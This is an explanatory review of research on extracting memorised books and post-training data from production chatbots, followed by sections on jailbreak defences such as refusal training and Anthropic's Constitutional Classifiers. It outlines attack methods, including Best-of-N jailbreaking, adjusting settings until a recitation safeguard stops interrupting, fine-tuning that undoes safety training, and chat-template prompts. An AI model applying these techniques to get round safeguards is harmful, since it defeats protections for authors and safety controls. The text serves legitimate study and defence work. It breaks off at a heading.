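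### A short opening, then requests to continue

The researchers chose thirteen books, eleven of them under copyright in the United States. All thirteen are in Books3, which has circulated since 2020, so developers had access to them long before the models' training cutoffs. The companies haven't published lists of what they trained on.

In the first phase, the researchers gave a model a short opening from a book and told it to continue. They gave its answer a score of up to 1, based on the longest stretch of text it shared with the book's next lines. A score of at least 0.6 counted as a success.

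Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text when asked plainly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did not, so the researchers used Best-of-N, trying up to 10,000 altered versions of the request. This search works better on books than on harmful requests in one respect, because a program can compare the model's output with the book instead of relying on a judge's opinion.

In the second phase, the researchers repeatedly asked the model to continue until it refused, wrote something like "THE END", returned an error or reached the request limit. They then joined the answers and compared the result with the book. The only text they supplied from the book was its opening. The 50-token test that Cooper and colleagues used on open-weight models is less demanding because it gives the model the true beginning of every passage.

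Each page a model recites makes the model more likely to recite the next one. Reciting pages may also make the model less likely to refuse, as its earlier answers do in the Crescendo jailbreak.

As a control, the researchers tried a fourteenth book, Gareth Brown's novel *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, which was published on 31 July 2025, at least six months after each model's training data ended. All four models failed the first phase on it, so the probe's success on other books can't come from a general ability to guess how a novel continues. But the researchers never ran the second phase on the control, and therefore have no score for a long attempt at a book the model hadn't seen.

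### Near-verbatim recall

A recitation of a whole novel needs a different measure from a 50-token passage. If the test required an exact match, one wrong word in the first chapter would make the whole attempt a failure. If it counted every word the two texts had in common, any two English novels would score well. Ahmed and colleagues instead measure near-verbatim recall, or nv-recall, the share of a book's words found in long, ordered, almost exact passages of the output:

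$$\text{nv-recall} = \frac{m}{|B|}$$

Here $|B|$ is the number of words in the book and $m$ is the number of matching words in the passages that count.

To find those passages, a program first removes superficial differences between the two texts, such as capitals and styles of quotation mark. It looks for the longest run of words that appears in both, then repeats the search in the text before that run and in the text after it. This produces a list of matching blocks in the same order in both texts. The program then joins neighbouring blocks in two rounds:

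1. It joins blocks separated by no more than two words, then discards any block shorter than 20 words.
2. It joins the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words, then discards any block shorter than 100 words.

In both rounds, the gap must be about the same length in the book as in the output, which helps keep the program from joining unrelated passages.

For example, a model reproducing a 1,000-word text might get 60 words right, one wrong, and the next 50 right. The program joins the two matches into a block of 110 words, leaving out the wrong one. Elsewhere, the output contains a single match of 80 words with no other match nearby. The program drops this block in the second round because it is too short. The score is 110 out of 1,000, or 11%, although 190 words match exactly.

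The discarded 80 words would pass the usual test for memorisation, which requires 50 tokens, or about 38 words. Ahmed and colleagues chose a stricter rule, accepting that it would miss some genuine extraction. The measure also misses passages the model recites out of order, and it counts a passage only once, however often the model repeats it.

Cooper (2026), one of the researchers, has since explained in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* why a minimum length matters. A model that produces "two cups on the table" could have memorised the phrase from a particular novel, or could have produced it because it is ordinary English. Each further word multiplies the possible continuations, so a coincidence soon becomes implausible. Cooper also asks for prompts that don't give away the text, a control on unseen books and a statement of costs.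 These standards are sensible, and the book study does well by them, though that is unsurprising because Cooper helped to design it.

Nv-recall ignores whatever else the model wrote, so a high score doesn't mean that the output is a clean copy. When the researchers tried to extract *The Hobbit*, a book of about 95,000 words, Claude produced 167,000 words. These included 70% of the novel, but the novel's text made up only 40% of the output, and a reader without a copy of the book would have had trouble identifying it.

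### Results for the first Harry Potter book

Ahmed and colleagues give most prominence to *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, from which they extracted thousands of words with every model.

| Model | Best-of-N attempts | nv-recall | Longest passage | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
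| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |

The number of attempts counts those up to and including Best-of-N's highest-scoring attempt in the first phase, so an earlier one may have been good enough. An appendix to the paper gives slightly lower recall for the same runs: 92.3%, 74.0%, 69.0% and 3.9%. The discrepancy doesn't affect any conclusion here, but it is a reason not to put much weight on differences of a few percentage points.

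The researchers found it remarkable that Gemini and Grok needed no jailbreak and began reciting after a plain request to continue. In 2023, ChatGPT had seemed to leak almost nothing until users found a strange prompt, so one might have expected safety training to make some trickery necessary.

"No jailbreak" is accurate only for that first phase. In early runs, Gemini's safeguard against reciting copyrighted material eventually cut off the text, and the researchers adjusted their requests and settings for the different models until safeguards seldom interrupted them. Bypassing that safeguard would count as a jailbreak in the broad sense.

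According to The Decoder, Claude was expensive because it had to process long contexts, while GPT-4.1 was cheap because it refused early. Each request to continue included the conversation so far, so Claude processed about 29 million input tokens to write 118,000 output tokens.

The $2.44 for Gemini covers one successful run. The researchers tried a range of settings on this book to find ones that worked well, and all the Gemini runs on it cost $171.26 in total. Someone who already knew the best settings would have paid only $2.44.

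Claude's nearly complete copy cost far more than a new paperback, and the researchers repeat an earlier remark that "there are easier and more effective ways to pirate a book". Gemini's version cost less than a paperback but lacked about a quarter of the text. For most readers, neither is an attractive substitute. The low price matters more if somebody wants to extract many books, or if a model recites long passages to users who weren't trying to copy anything, though the study didn't test how often that happens.

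### The other books

The results for the other books varied much more. The table gives nv-recall from the paper's appendix, and a dash means the appendix has no result.

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 97.5% | – | 9.4% | 14.8% |
| *1984* | 95.5% | 3.6% | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| *Frankenstein* | 94.3% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| *The Hobbit* | 70.2% | 2.0% | 5.2% | 7.2% |
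| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 35.6% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 10.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 5.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| *Beloved* | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0% |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 0.8% | – | 0% | 0% |
| *Catch-22* | 0.1% | – | 0.1% | 0% |

Of these 41 runs, 33 recovered 10% of the book or less. If the four Harry Potter runs from the previous table are included, the median is about 2%. Only Claude recited more than 15% of any book other than Harry Potter.

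The table omits the thirteenth book, Courtney Milan's historical romance *The Duchess War*, because no model got past the first phase with it. Like the others, it was in Books3, so a book's presence in a widely used collection doesn't mean that an outsider can extract it.

A small percentage of a long book can still be a lot of text. Grok's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* comes to about 3,700 words and GPT-4.1's 4.0% of the first Harry Potter book to about 3,200, each roughly the length of a short story.

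The run on *A Game of Thrones* also shows that nv-recall counts almost none of an imitation written in different words. GPT-4.1 continued the opening for several thousand words with the novel's characters and events, including a young lord who fights pale creatures in a forest, but not its wording. The paper's main text reports no extraction from this run, while the appendix reports 226 matching words. All four models produced text of this kind, with a book's characters, plot elements and themes but not its sentences. Ahmed and colleagues read only some of it and did not measure how much there was. Copyright law can cover more than word-for-word copying, so an output with low nv-recall could still infringe.

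### Why the scores don't rank the models

Ahmed and colleagues wanted to know whether extraction was possible, so they adapted the procedure to each model to get as much text as they could. They say repeatedly that their results therefore don't show that Claude memorised the most and GPT-4.1 the least.

The researchers used the Best-of-N jailbreak on two of the four models but not on Gemini or Grok, where it might have changed the results. The models also had different limits on the length of each answer and the number of requests. For *The Hobbit*, the researchers gave Claude 1,000 requests instead of the usual 600 because it was still producing text from the novel. Some of Grok's runs stopped early because xAI's server returned an error.

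Even comparisons between books for the same model can be misleading. The researchers chose Gemini's settings in experiments on the first Harry Potter book, then used them for every other book. Those settings were the best of the nine tested combinations for Harry Potter but not for *The Great Gatsby*. The settings may therefore explain some of the gap between Gemini's 76.8% on Harry Potter and 9.4% on *Gatsby*.

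The models can also be ranked in more than one way. Claude did worst by the amount of Harry Potter text recovered, while Gemini and Grok did worst by the effort needed to get a first answer, since they required no special effort. A company that wanted to know whether its model was safer than a competitor's would need a much larger study that tested every model under the same conditions.

### What a refusal can hide

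In the main experiments, GPT-4.1's score mostly reflects where it stopped. With Harry Potter, it reached the end of the first chapter, output a statement that it had done so, and then refused to continue. For every book that yielded text from GPT-4.1, the text came from the first chapter. Like OpenAI's fix for the repeated-word attack, a refusal leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it doesn't show whether the model memorized the rest of the book.

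The researchers then went through each book chapter by chapter, giving the model the first sentence of each chapter and trying again when it refused. GPT-4.1 sometimes answered a request that it had refused earlier. This method extracted more of the training data, which shows that the main experiment had missed memorised text. But the opening sentences gave the model more help, and the requests to GPT-4.1 to continue the first Harry Potter book cost up to $22.36, compared with $1.37 for the main run.

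The result can also depend on whether someone uses the API or the app. The main experiments used the companies' APIs, but in an early trial with the ChatGPT web app, the researchers extracted the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby*, which they couldn't reliably do through the API. The procedure also worked in Claude's app. The researchers didn't test the apps systematically, so this doesn't show that apps are generally easier to attack, but an API test may underestimate what an ordinary user could obtain.

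A model can also lose its place without refusing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 99% chance of reciting each page of a 300-page book correctly if the previous page was correct, and that it never recovers after a mistake. On average it would recite about 94 pages before the first mistake, so its recall would be around 31%. If a tester started it at the top of any page, it would recite that page correctly 99% of the time. The difference is entirely due to making the model continue from its own output.

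Production models can return to a book's wording after departing from it. Gemini's output contained about 61,000 words of Harry Potter, and the longest unbroken passage was 9,070 words, so the output must have included at least seven separate passages and returned to the book's wording at least six times. By the same calculation, Claude's output included at least twelve passages, even though it contained nearly the whole book. But on other books, Ahmed and colleagues observed that the output often followed part of the first chapter and then diverged. They describe their results as a loose lower bound on what the models have memorised.

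### Famous books and best runs

For the thirteen books, the researchers mostly picked titles that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily in the earlier study by Cooper and colleagues. These are some of the most widely read and quoted novels in English, so an average over them would greatly exaggerate the risk to an ordinary book.

Even among these books, how much one model had memorised was a poor predictor of how much another would recite. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised much of *Beloved*, but Claude recited only 2% of it, and the other three models recited less. The procedure may have failed to extract text these models had memorised, or they may have learned the book less thoroughly than Llama did. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

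There was a second round of selection, because for most combinations of model and book the paper reports only the run that extracted the most text. These results don't show what a typical attempt would produce. The researchers deliberately varied the settings, and the choice of settings made a large difference with Gemini.

Neither kind of selection weakens the study's answer, because one clear case is enough to show that somebody can extract a whole book from a production model, and the study found four with Claude. Luck can't explain how a model wrote 95,000 words of *1984* in the right order after a short opening. Selection does matter for wider conclusions, such as how much of an average author's work a chatbot could recite.

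Press coverage has sometimes claimed more than the data support. The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026) reported that all four models had stored large portions of some books. The data support this for Claude, and also for Gemini and Grok, though the evidence for those two comes from one Harry Potter novel. The main experiments never recovered more than 4% of a book from GPT-4.1, and the evidence that it stored more comes from the chapter-by-chapter runs, which gave the model more help.

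### The companies' responses and newer models

Ahmed and colleagues disclosed their findings to the providers and received acknowledgements of receipt, which don't commit a company to any view of the results or to a fix.

*AI's Memorization Crisis* quotes letters that some of the companies sent to the US Copyright Office in 2023. OpenAI wrote that "models do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and Google wrote that no copy of the training data is present in the model. These statements were about earlier models. They are true if a copy has to be something like a readable file, since the parameters are only numbers. But a model that can write out three quarters of a novel from its opening lines must contain the information needed to do so.

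The Decoder mentions a team at Carnegie Mellon University that used a method called RECAP to reconstruct copyrighted text, and tested models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* also reports long passages of books from a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro, but because of the fine-tuning, the result doesn't confirm that prompts alone are enough.

The book study may no longer be exactly repeatable. The researchers confined their tests to the period from mid-August to mid-September 2025 because companies change their production systems without notice. All four models have since been superseded, and no one seems to have published a replication on the leading models of 2026. Their developers may have made recitation harder by improving the filters or removing more duplicates from the training data, but larger models and longer training would make it easier. Anthropic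 evidently still considers recitation a problem, judging by the rules against reciting lyrics and books in Claude Fable 5.1's system prompt.

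## What do fine-tuning and open weights reveal that prompts do not?

When a chatbot doesn't recite a book, its safety training may have removed the text from its parameters or only made the model unlikely to produce it. A failed prompt doesn't show which happened. The repeated-word attack showed that ChatGPT still contained some memorised text after safety training, but it could show this only for passages that a prompt could extract.

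Researchers have therefore tried changing the model as well as the prompt. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Anyone with enough computing power can do this to an open-weight model, and some companies sell it as a service, where customers upload examples and get a private version of a production model. Fine-tuning can undo safety training. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* cites earlier work in which ten harmful examples were enough to do this, and even harmless examples weakened the safety training. If a model reproduces a memorised text after fine-tuning on unrelated material, its safety training can't have removed that text.

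### Turning a chatbot back into a text predictor

Nasr and colleagues added an attack of this kind to the 2025 version of their study, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*. According to *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, they fine-tuned production models to continue text as a base model does, then prompted them with random text or the true beginnings of documents and extracted memorised passages of at least 50 tokens.

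Ko and colleagues compared a version of this attack with their own on three open-weight chatbots. In their own attack, they fine-tuned each chatbot on questions paired with answers to different questions, to weaken its assistant behaviour and make it less certain of its predictions. They then used prompts that a program had optimised to keep the chatbot's uncertainty high. For each attack, they collected 500 outputs and counted those containing a 50-token match with public training datasets.

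| Model | Tuned to continue text, exact match | Tuned on mismatched answers, exact match | Tuned on mismatched answers, up to 10 tokens different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 1.4% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | 1.0% | 6.0% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | 0.2% | 2.8% | 10.6% |

The 18.8% extraction rate in the paper's introduction includes passages with up to a fifth of their tokens wrong. Exact extraction stayed between 2.8% and 6.0%. These rates are shares of outputs, so they can't be compared with the share of a book that a model recites. They are also minimums, because Meta hasn't published the Llama models' training data.

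Fine-tuning didn't help by itself. On Llama 2 Chat, the optimised prompts produced exact matches in 1.2% of outputs without tuning, 0.7% after tuning on ordinary data and 3.0% after tuning on mismatched answers. With 500 outputs, the difference between 1.2% and 3.0% is only nine outputs, so the experiment would be worth repeating on a larger scale.

The base version of Llama 2 70B, which has no safety training, produced exact matches in 22.2% of outputs, compared with 3.0% for the tuned chatbot. These results alone can't show whether the training that turned the base model into a chatbot destroyed much of the memorised text or the attack failed to reach it.

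### From plot summaries to the original wording

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* tested whole books and extracted much more text. The study divided books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o write a detailed summary of each. It then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand the summaries into the original excerpts, a task similar to what a commercial writing assistant does. Finally, it gave the tuned models summaries of books that weren't in the tuning data.

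For 30 of the 81 test books, the tuning data came from the same author's other books. For the other 51, by 32 authors, it was only novels by Haruki Murakami. A model could not have learned to reproduce *The Hunger Games* from Murakami's novels alone.

The researchers collected 100 answers to each summary and compared them with the whole book. They counted a word of the book as covered if it fell inside a match of at least five consecutive words with any answer. For a book $B$,

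$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|B|}\,\Big|\bigcup_{i,t} M(g_{i,t}, B)\Big|$$

where $g_{i,t}$ is answer number $t$ to summary $i$ and $M$ is the set of word positions in the book that it matches. Phrases of five or more words that also appeared in the summary didn't count.

Across the 81 books, GPT-4o's average coverage before tuning was 7.4%, and it never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. After tuning, average coverage for the three models was 35.2% on books by the tuning author and 48.5% on books by other authors. The two groups contained different books, and the second had more bestsellers, so the higher figure doesn't mean that Murakami's novels are unusually good tuning data. When the researchers replaced Murakami with five randomly chosen authors, coverage hardly changed.

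The table shows results for GPT-4o after tuning on Murakami.

| Book | Coverage before tuning | Coverage after tuning | Longest passage in one answer | Distinct passages over 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 7.9% | 91.9% | 394 words | 249 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 9.8% | 79.2% | 467 words | 485 |
| *The Handmaid's Tale* | 6.3% | 72.3% | 425 words | 551 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 10.8% | 69.2% | 444 words | 1,256 |
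| *Between the World and Me* | 4.8% | 53.8% | 354 words | 106 |
| *The Love Hypothesis* | 5.2% | 43.0% | 17 words | 0 |
| *Human Acts* | 6.3% | 25.4% | 15 words | 0 |

The paper's main result is that tuned models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. However, this coverage measure is generous because the 100 answers to each summary together contain roughly 100 times as many words as the excerpt, which gives short phrases many chances to match. Coverage of *The Love Hypothesis* was 43%, yet no answer contained more than 17 consecutive words of the novel.

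In the tests on other authors' books, matches of only five to nine words made up 76.6% of the covered words, and passages of 50 words or more made up 5.6%. Passages that long covered roughly 3% of an average book, but they covered much more of the famous books, including 69% of *Coraline* and 44% of *The Hunger Games*.

The difference in measures also makes it hard to say how much tuning adds to prompting. In the earlier attempt to extract books with prompts alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.0% on near-verbatim recall of *The Hunger Games*. After tuning, its coverage of the novel was 67%, but its longest unbroken passage was 76 words, and near-verbatim recall counts only blocks of at least 100 words. The tuned model still produced 462 distinct passages of more than 20 words. Google's recitation filter also blocked some of its answers, so the model may have stored more than its score indicates.

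This method also wouldn't let somebody read a book for free. The summaries were written from the book and were about half as long as the excerpts, and the researchers needed the book again to find the genuine passages among the answers. The experiment is much better evidence of what a model has stored than of how much someone could pirate from it.

### Did tuning uncover the text or teach it?

Coverage rises after tuning partly because tuning teaches a model to write like a novelist, which helps it match phrases in any novel. The researchers compared answers that tuned models had written for one book with an unrelated book. Average coverage was 11.1%, higher than the 7.4% that GPT-4o, before tuning, had scored on the books it was asked about. Two unrelated books compared directly had a coverage of only 0.9%.

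The 11.1% is therefore a better baseline than the score before tuning, but it may still be too low. An answer about the right book shares its characters and events, which makes short matches more likely even without memorisation. This might explain some of the coverage of *The Love Hypothesis*, but not a match of 467 consecutive words.

The researchers also tested whether the wording could have come from the summaries, which kept the names and the order of events. They measured how much each summary overlapped with its excerpt and compared that with the length of the longest passage the model reproduced. Across more than 73,000 combinations of model and excerpt, the correlations were all close to zero.

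Some of the models' mistakes are even better evidence against this explanation. Of the passages longer than 20 words that tuned GPT-4o reproduced, 39.9% came from a different excerpt than the one summarized, compared with 21.1% for Gemini and 14.3% for DeepSeek. In one case, DeepSeek was given a summary of a discussion about dignity in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day* and reproduced a long passage on the same subject from later in the novel. A summary can't supply the wording of a passage it doesn't describe. These mistakes also mean that a writing assistant tuned on one author could reproduce a passage its user didn't ask for.

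Another control kept the task the same but changed the tuning data. Tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, extracted about as much of *The Handmaid's Tale* as tuning on Murakami. Tuning on machine-written stories raised coverage only slightly and produced almost no long passages, so practice at expanding summaries isn't enough to extract much of the book. The conference abstract of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* calls the result for machine-written stories "near-zero extraction", which describes the long passages better than the coverage.

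The researchers think Woolf's novels work because they were almost certainly in the models' pre-training data, so training on them again reactivates what the models learned. That is plausible, but the difference in style between Woolf's novels and the machine-written stories could also explain the result, and the comparison used only one test book. Tuning on literary novels too recent to have been in the pre-training data would help distinguish the two explanations. If those novels worked as well as Woolf's, the style of the tuning data would matter more than whether the model had seen it before.

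The most direct test used Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta has released both the base model and the version trained to act as an assistant, so researchers could measure the same books at three stages. Coverage was 92.0% in the base model, fell to between 10.5% and 24.5% in the assistant version, and rose to between 49.7% and 80.3% after tuning on Murakami's novels. Two French novels followed the same pattern. The tuning data was entirely in English, so it couldn't have supplied the French wording, which the base model could already produce.

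For these books, the assistant training mostly hid the text. It may also have removed some of it, since coverage didn't fully return to its earlier level, although better tuning might have recovered more. This is consistent with the low rates Ko and colleagues found, because they looked for exact 50-token passages from anywhere in the training data, while this experiment asked about particular books and counted much shorter matches.

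The book experiments would be more convincing with a control on unseen text, because all 81 test books came out before the models' knowledge cutoffs. If the tuned models were also given summaries of newer novels, their coverage of those novels would show how many short matches come from style, names and plot rather than memorization. I would expect few or no long matches. This control would matter most for books like *Human Acts*, where there are no long matches to show whether the model memorized the text.

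Fine-tuning probably teaches the models a new behavior, which is to answer a plot summary with the original wording. The controls show that the models did not learn the wording itself from fine-tuning, at least for the long passages.

### Extracting the examples used after pre-training

Chatbots can also memorise the examples that developers use after pre-training to teach them to follow instructions, refuse requests or solve maths problems. Developers often keep these examples secret from competitors. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that an open-weight model may produce these examples when given almost no prompt.

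One method uses the chat template, whose markers usually appear only in post-training, so a model learns to associate them with the kind of text that follows them there. When researchers gave the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, it wrote a question and then answered it.

To check whether the user marker mattered, they generated 1,000 texts from OLMo 2 13B with it and 1,000 with only the marker that begins a document. They compared each text with the most similar example in the model's published training data. The average similarity, where 1 is the highest possible, was 0.892 with the user marker and 0.857 without it. The difference is modest but in the direction they predicted.

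The method requires control over the template, which people have when they run a model themselves. When a company hosts the model, its software adds the markers, so an attacker would have to imitate them with ordinary text. Barbero and colleagues didn't test this imitation.

### Why they measured similarity of meaning

Comparing the characters of two texts can miss a copied exercise. A common measure uses the edit distance $d(a,b)$, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn text $a$ into text $b$:

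$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{d(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

In one case, OLMo 2 produced a multiple-choice maths problem with the same question and correct answer as a training example, but with different wrong options. The score was 0.699, well below the usual threshold of 0.9. By this measure, the model seemed to have memorised almost nothing.

Barbero and colleagues instead used a separate model to turn each text into a single embedding that represents its meaning, then compared the embeddings. The same pair of maths problems scored 0.986. They chose a threshold of 0.95 after reading examples at different scores, and estimate that matching characters would have missed at least 90% of the data they could extract.

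This makes sense for the researchers' purpose, because a competitor can train a model just as well on a maths problem whose wrong answer options have changed. To test how useful the texts were, the researchers generated about 930,000 examples, filtered them, and trained a smaller OLMo 2 base model on them. On most of eight benchmarks, this model did about as well as one trained on the original examples, but it was much worse at following precise instructions (50% against 66%).

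However, similarity of meaning is weaker evidence of memorisation than a 50-token match. Exercises on the same topic resemble each other, so a model could write a new one that scores highly. Data can also be useful for training without being memorised. The matching maths problem is stronger evidence than its score alone, because both solutions write 12³ as "(12)3", apparently the same formatting error, which a model solving the problem afresh would have little reason to make.

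A good control would be a set of examples that came from the same sources but were left out of training. If the model's texts resembled these as closely as they resembled the training examples, the similarity would show only that the model had learned what such exercises look like. If they resembled the training examples much more closely, memorisation would be the better explanation.

### The surprise from reinforcement learning

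A model could memorise examples from supervised training because that training raises the probability of the text in each one. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of only the model's own successful answers and does not train it to predict the question.

Barbero and colleagues extracted training questions from Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, a model that learned to solve problems through reinforcement learning on public data. When given the opening of its chat template, the model usually wrote a question, reasoning and an answer. Some questions matched the training data word for word, including one that asked for the quotient of two polynomials. The training data didn't include the reasoning, so the model generated it.

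The base model, Qwen 2.5, might already have seen these questions in pre-training, so the researchers compared the probabilities assigned to the training questions before and after reinforcement learning. Many questions became more likely, and some went from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$. If those were the chances on each attempt, the chance of producing such a question at least once in 100,000 attempts would rise from about one in a million to about 63%.

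This is good evidence that reinforcement learning made the questions easier to extract, but the training may have made all questions of that kind more likely. Measuring the same change for similar questions left out of the training would show how much of the increase was specific to the training questions. The researchers don't know the mechanism behind the increase.

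## What protects against jailbreaks and extraction, and how well?

Jailbreak defences are meant to stop a model from giving certain kinds of answer, while extraction defences are meant to keep particular wording out of its parameters or its output. A model can resist one kind of attack and still be vulnerable to the other. The repeated-word attack extracted training data from ChatGPT using a prompt that requested nothing forbidden, and a model that had memorised nothing could still write instructions for malware.

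### Refusal training

Safety training usually works from pairs of answers to the same request, one better than the other. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko describe direct preference optimisation, a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning that uses such pairs directly. For a harmful request $x$, let $y_c$ be the preferred answer, such as a refusal, and $y_r$ the rejected one. Training lowers

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

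averaged over all the pairs. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference copy, $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the refusal becomes more likely, relative to the reference copy, and the harmful answer less likely. Only requests in the dataset contribute to it, so nothing in the formula guarantees a refusal when the same request arrives as a poem or in Base64.

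Refusal training adds no computation when the model runs. Its main side effect is that models refuse some harmless requests that look like harmful ones.

Safety training alone does badly against a prepared attacker. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a Claude model that had safety training but no filters, and it refused only 14% of a set of jailbreak attempts. MLCommons compared the safety ratings of 39 models with their scores under jailbreak attack, and every model scored worse under attack.

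Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's training method, which spreads refusal over more of a model's neurons, cut the success of some attacks by up to about 90%. Their tests did not include fine-tuning.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic supplements refusal training mainly with two classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. Sharma and colleagues call them constitutional because their training starts from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids helping someone obtain restricted chemicals.

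A language model without safety training writes requests on each topic, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other programs translate and reword these examples or insert them into known jailbreaks. The classifiers train on the results. Anthropic can cover a new danger by editing the list of topics and generating new examples.

After every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. This lets users read the answer as the model writes it, instead of waiting for the classifier to check the finished text.

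Sharma and colleagues evaluated two versions of the system in different ways. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on the vast majority of forbidden requests in a subject. The attackers tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One person seemed to have succeeded, but a programming error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged the content.

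The prototype refused far too many harmless requests for a real product, so the researchers built a second version that covered only chemical weapons and tested it mainly with automated attacks. Anthropic reports that this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an extra 0.38% of requests in ordinary use and needed 23.7% more computing. The 3,000 hours of human testing often quoted with these figures were spent on the prototype. Anthropic has since received a report of one universal jailbreak through a bug bounty, a programme that pays people to report flaws.

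### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that each classifier in the first design judged only one half of the conversation, and that attackers had found ways to disguise requests and answers so that neither looked harmful alone. These disguises also make the model perform worse. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but 49% under one of these attacks and 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore receive poor advice, although the gap between the two attacks suggests that some disguises reduce performance much less than others.

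The researchers' first remedy was an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request. It took 50% more compute to run than the old pair. They then put a classifier that uses less compute in front of it, so that only suspicious conversations reached the exchange classifier. A false alarm at the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so the first classifier can be oversensitive.

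The final version replaces the first stage with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model has already computed. If $a_t$ stands for the model's activations at token $t$, the probe's estimate that the conversation is harmful is

$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot a_t + b)$$

where training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate for a 27-billion-parameter model, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly eight billion for a small separate classifier.

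Training the probe is awkward because each example has only one label, for the whole conversation. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards a 50% estimate throughout that paragraph. The researchers instead gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so that it could score the opening as harmless without a penalty. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens to keep a single odd token from triggering it.

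The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with a separate classifier's. The table compares the four systems in the study. All the attacks concerned weapons of mass destruction. A high-risk vulnerability is a single technique that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production requests refused |
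|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the saving in compute. The paper's headline figure is a fortyfold reduction compared with the exchange classifier, but the reduction is about 29-fold compared with the old pair of classifiers. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute used by Claude Opus 4.

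The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from the 0.38% published in 2025 to 0.05%. But the table lists a refusal rate of 0.073% for the old design as rebuilt for this study, and the drop from that rate is about a third. Two of the intermediate systems refused fewer requests than the final one.

The gain in robustness is less certain because there were so few successes. If the final system were as vulnerable as the old pair, one would expect 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and there would be one or none about 12% of the time by chance. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, but testers build on their earlier attempts. The rewards, the questions and the guarded model also changed between some of the rounds.

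Anthropic's claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak for the final system is true if "universal" means working on all eight questions. But the paper also defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on most of the questions in a subject, and the single high-risk vulnerability meets that definition. According to a footnote, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

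Anthropic also argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal activations. This seems reasonable for an attacker who can only send prompts. But the string that Arditi and colleagues studied lowered the activations associated with refusal, so a determined search might also find prompts that evade a probe that monitors activations.

Human testing is still a strength of both studies, because the testers could change their methods after each failure. Many published defences have been tested only against a fixed list of old jailbreaks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers adapted their attacks to twelve such defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

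### How current models hold up

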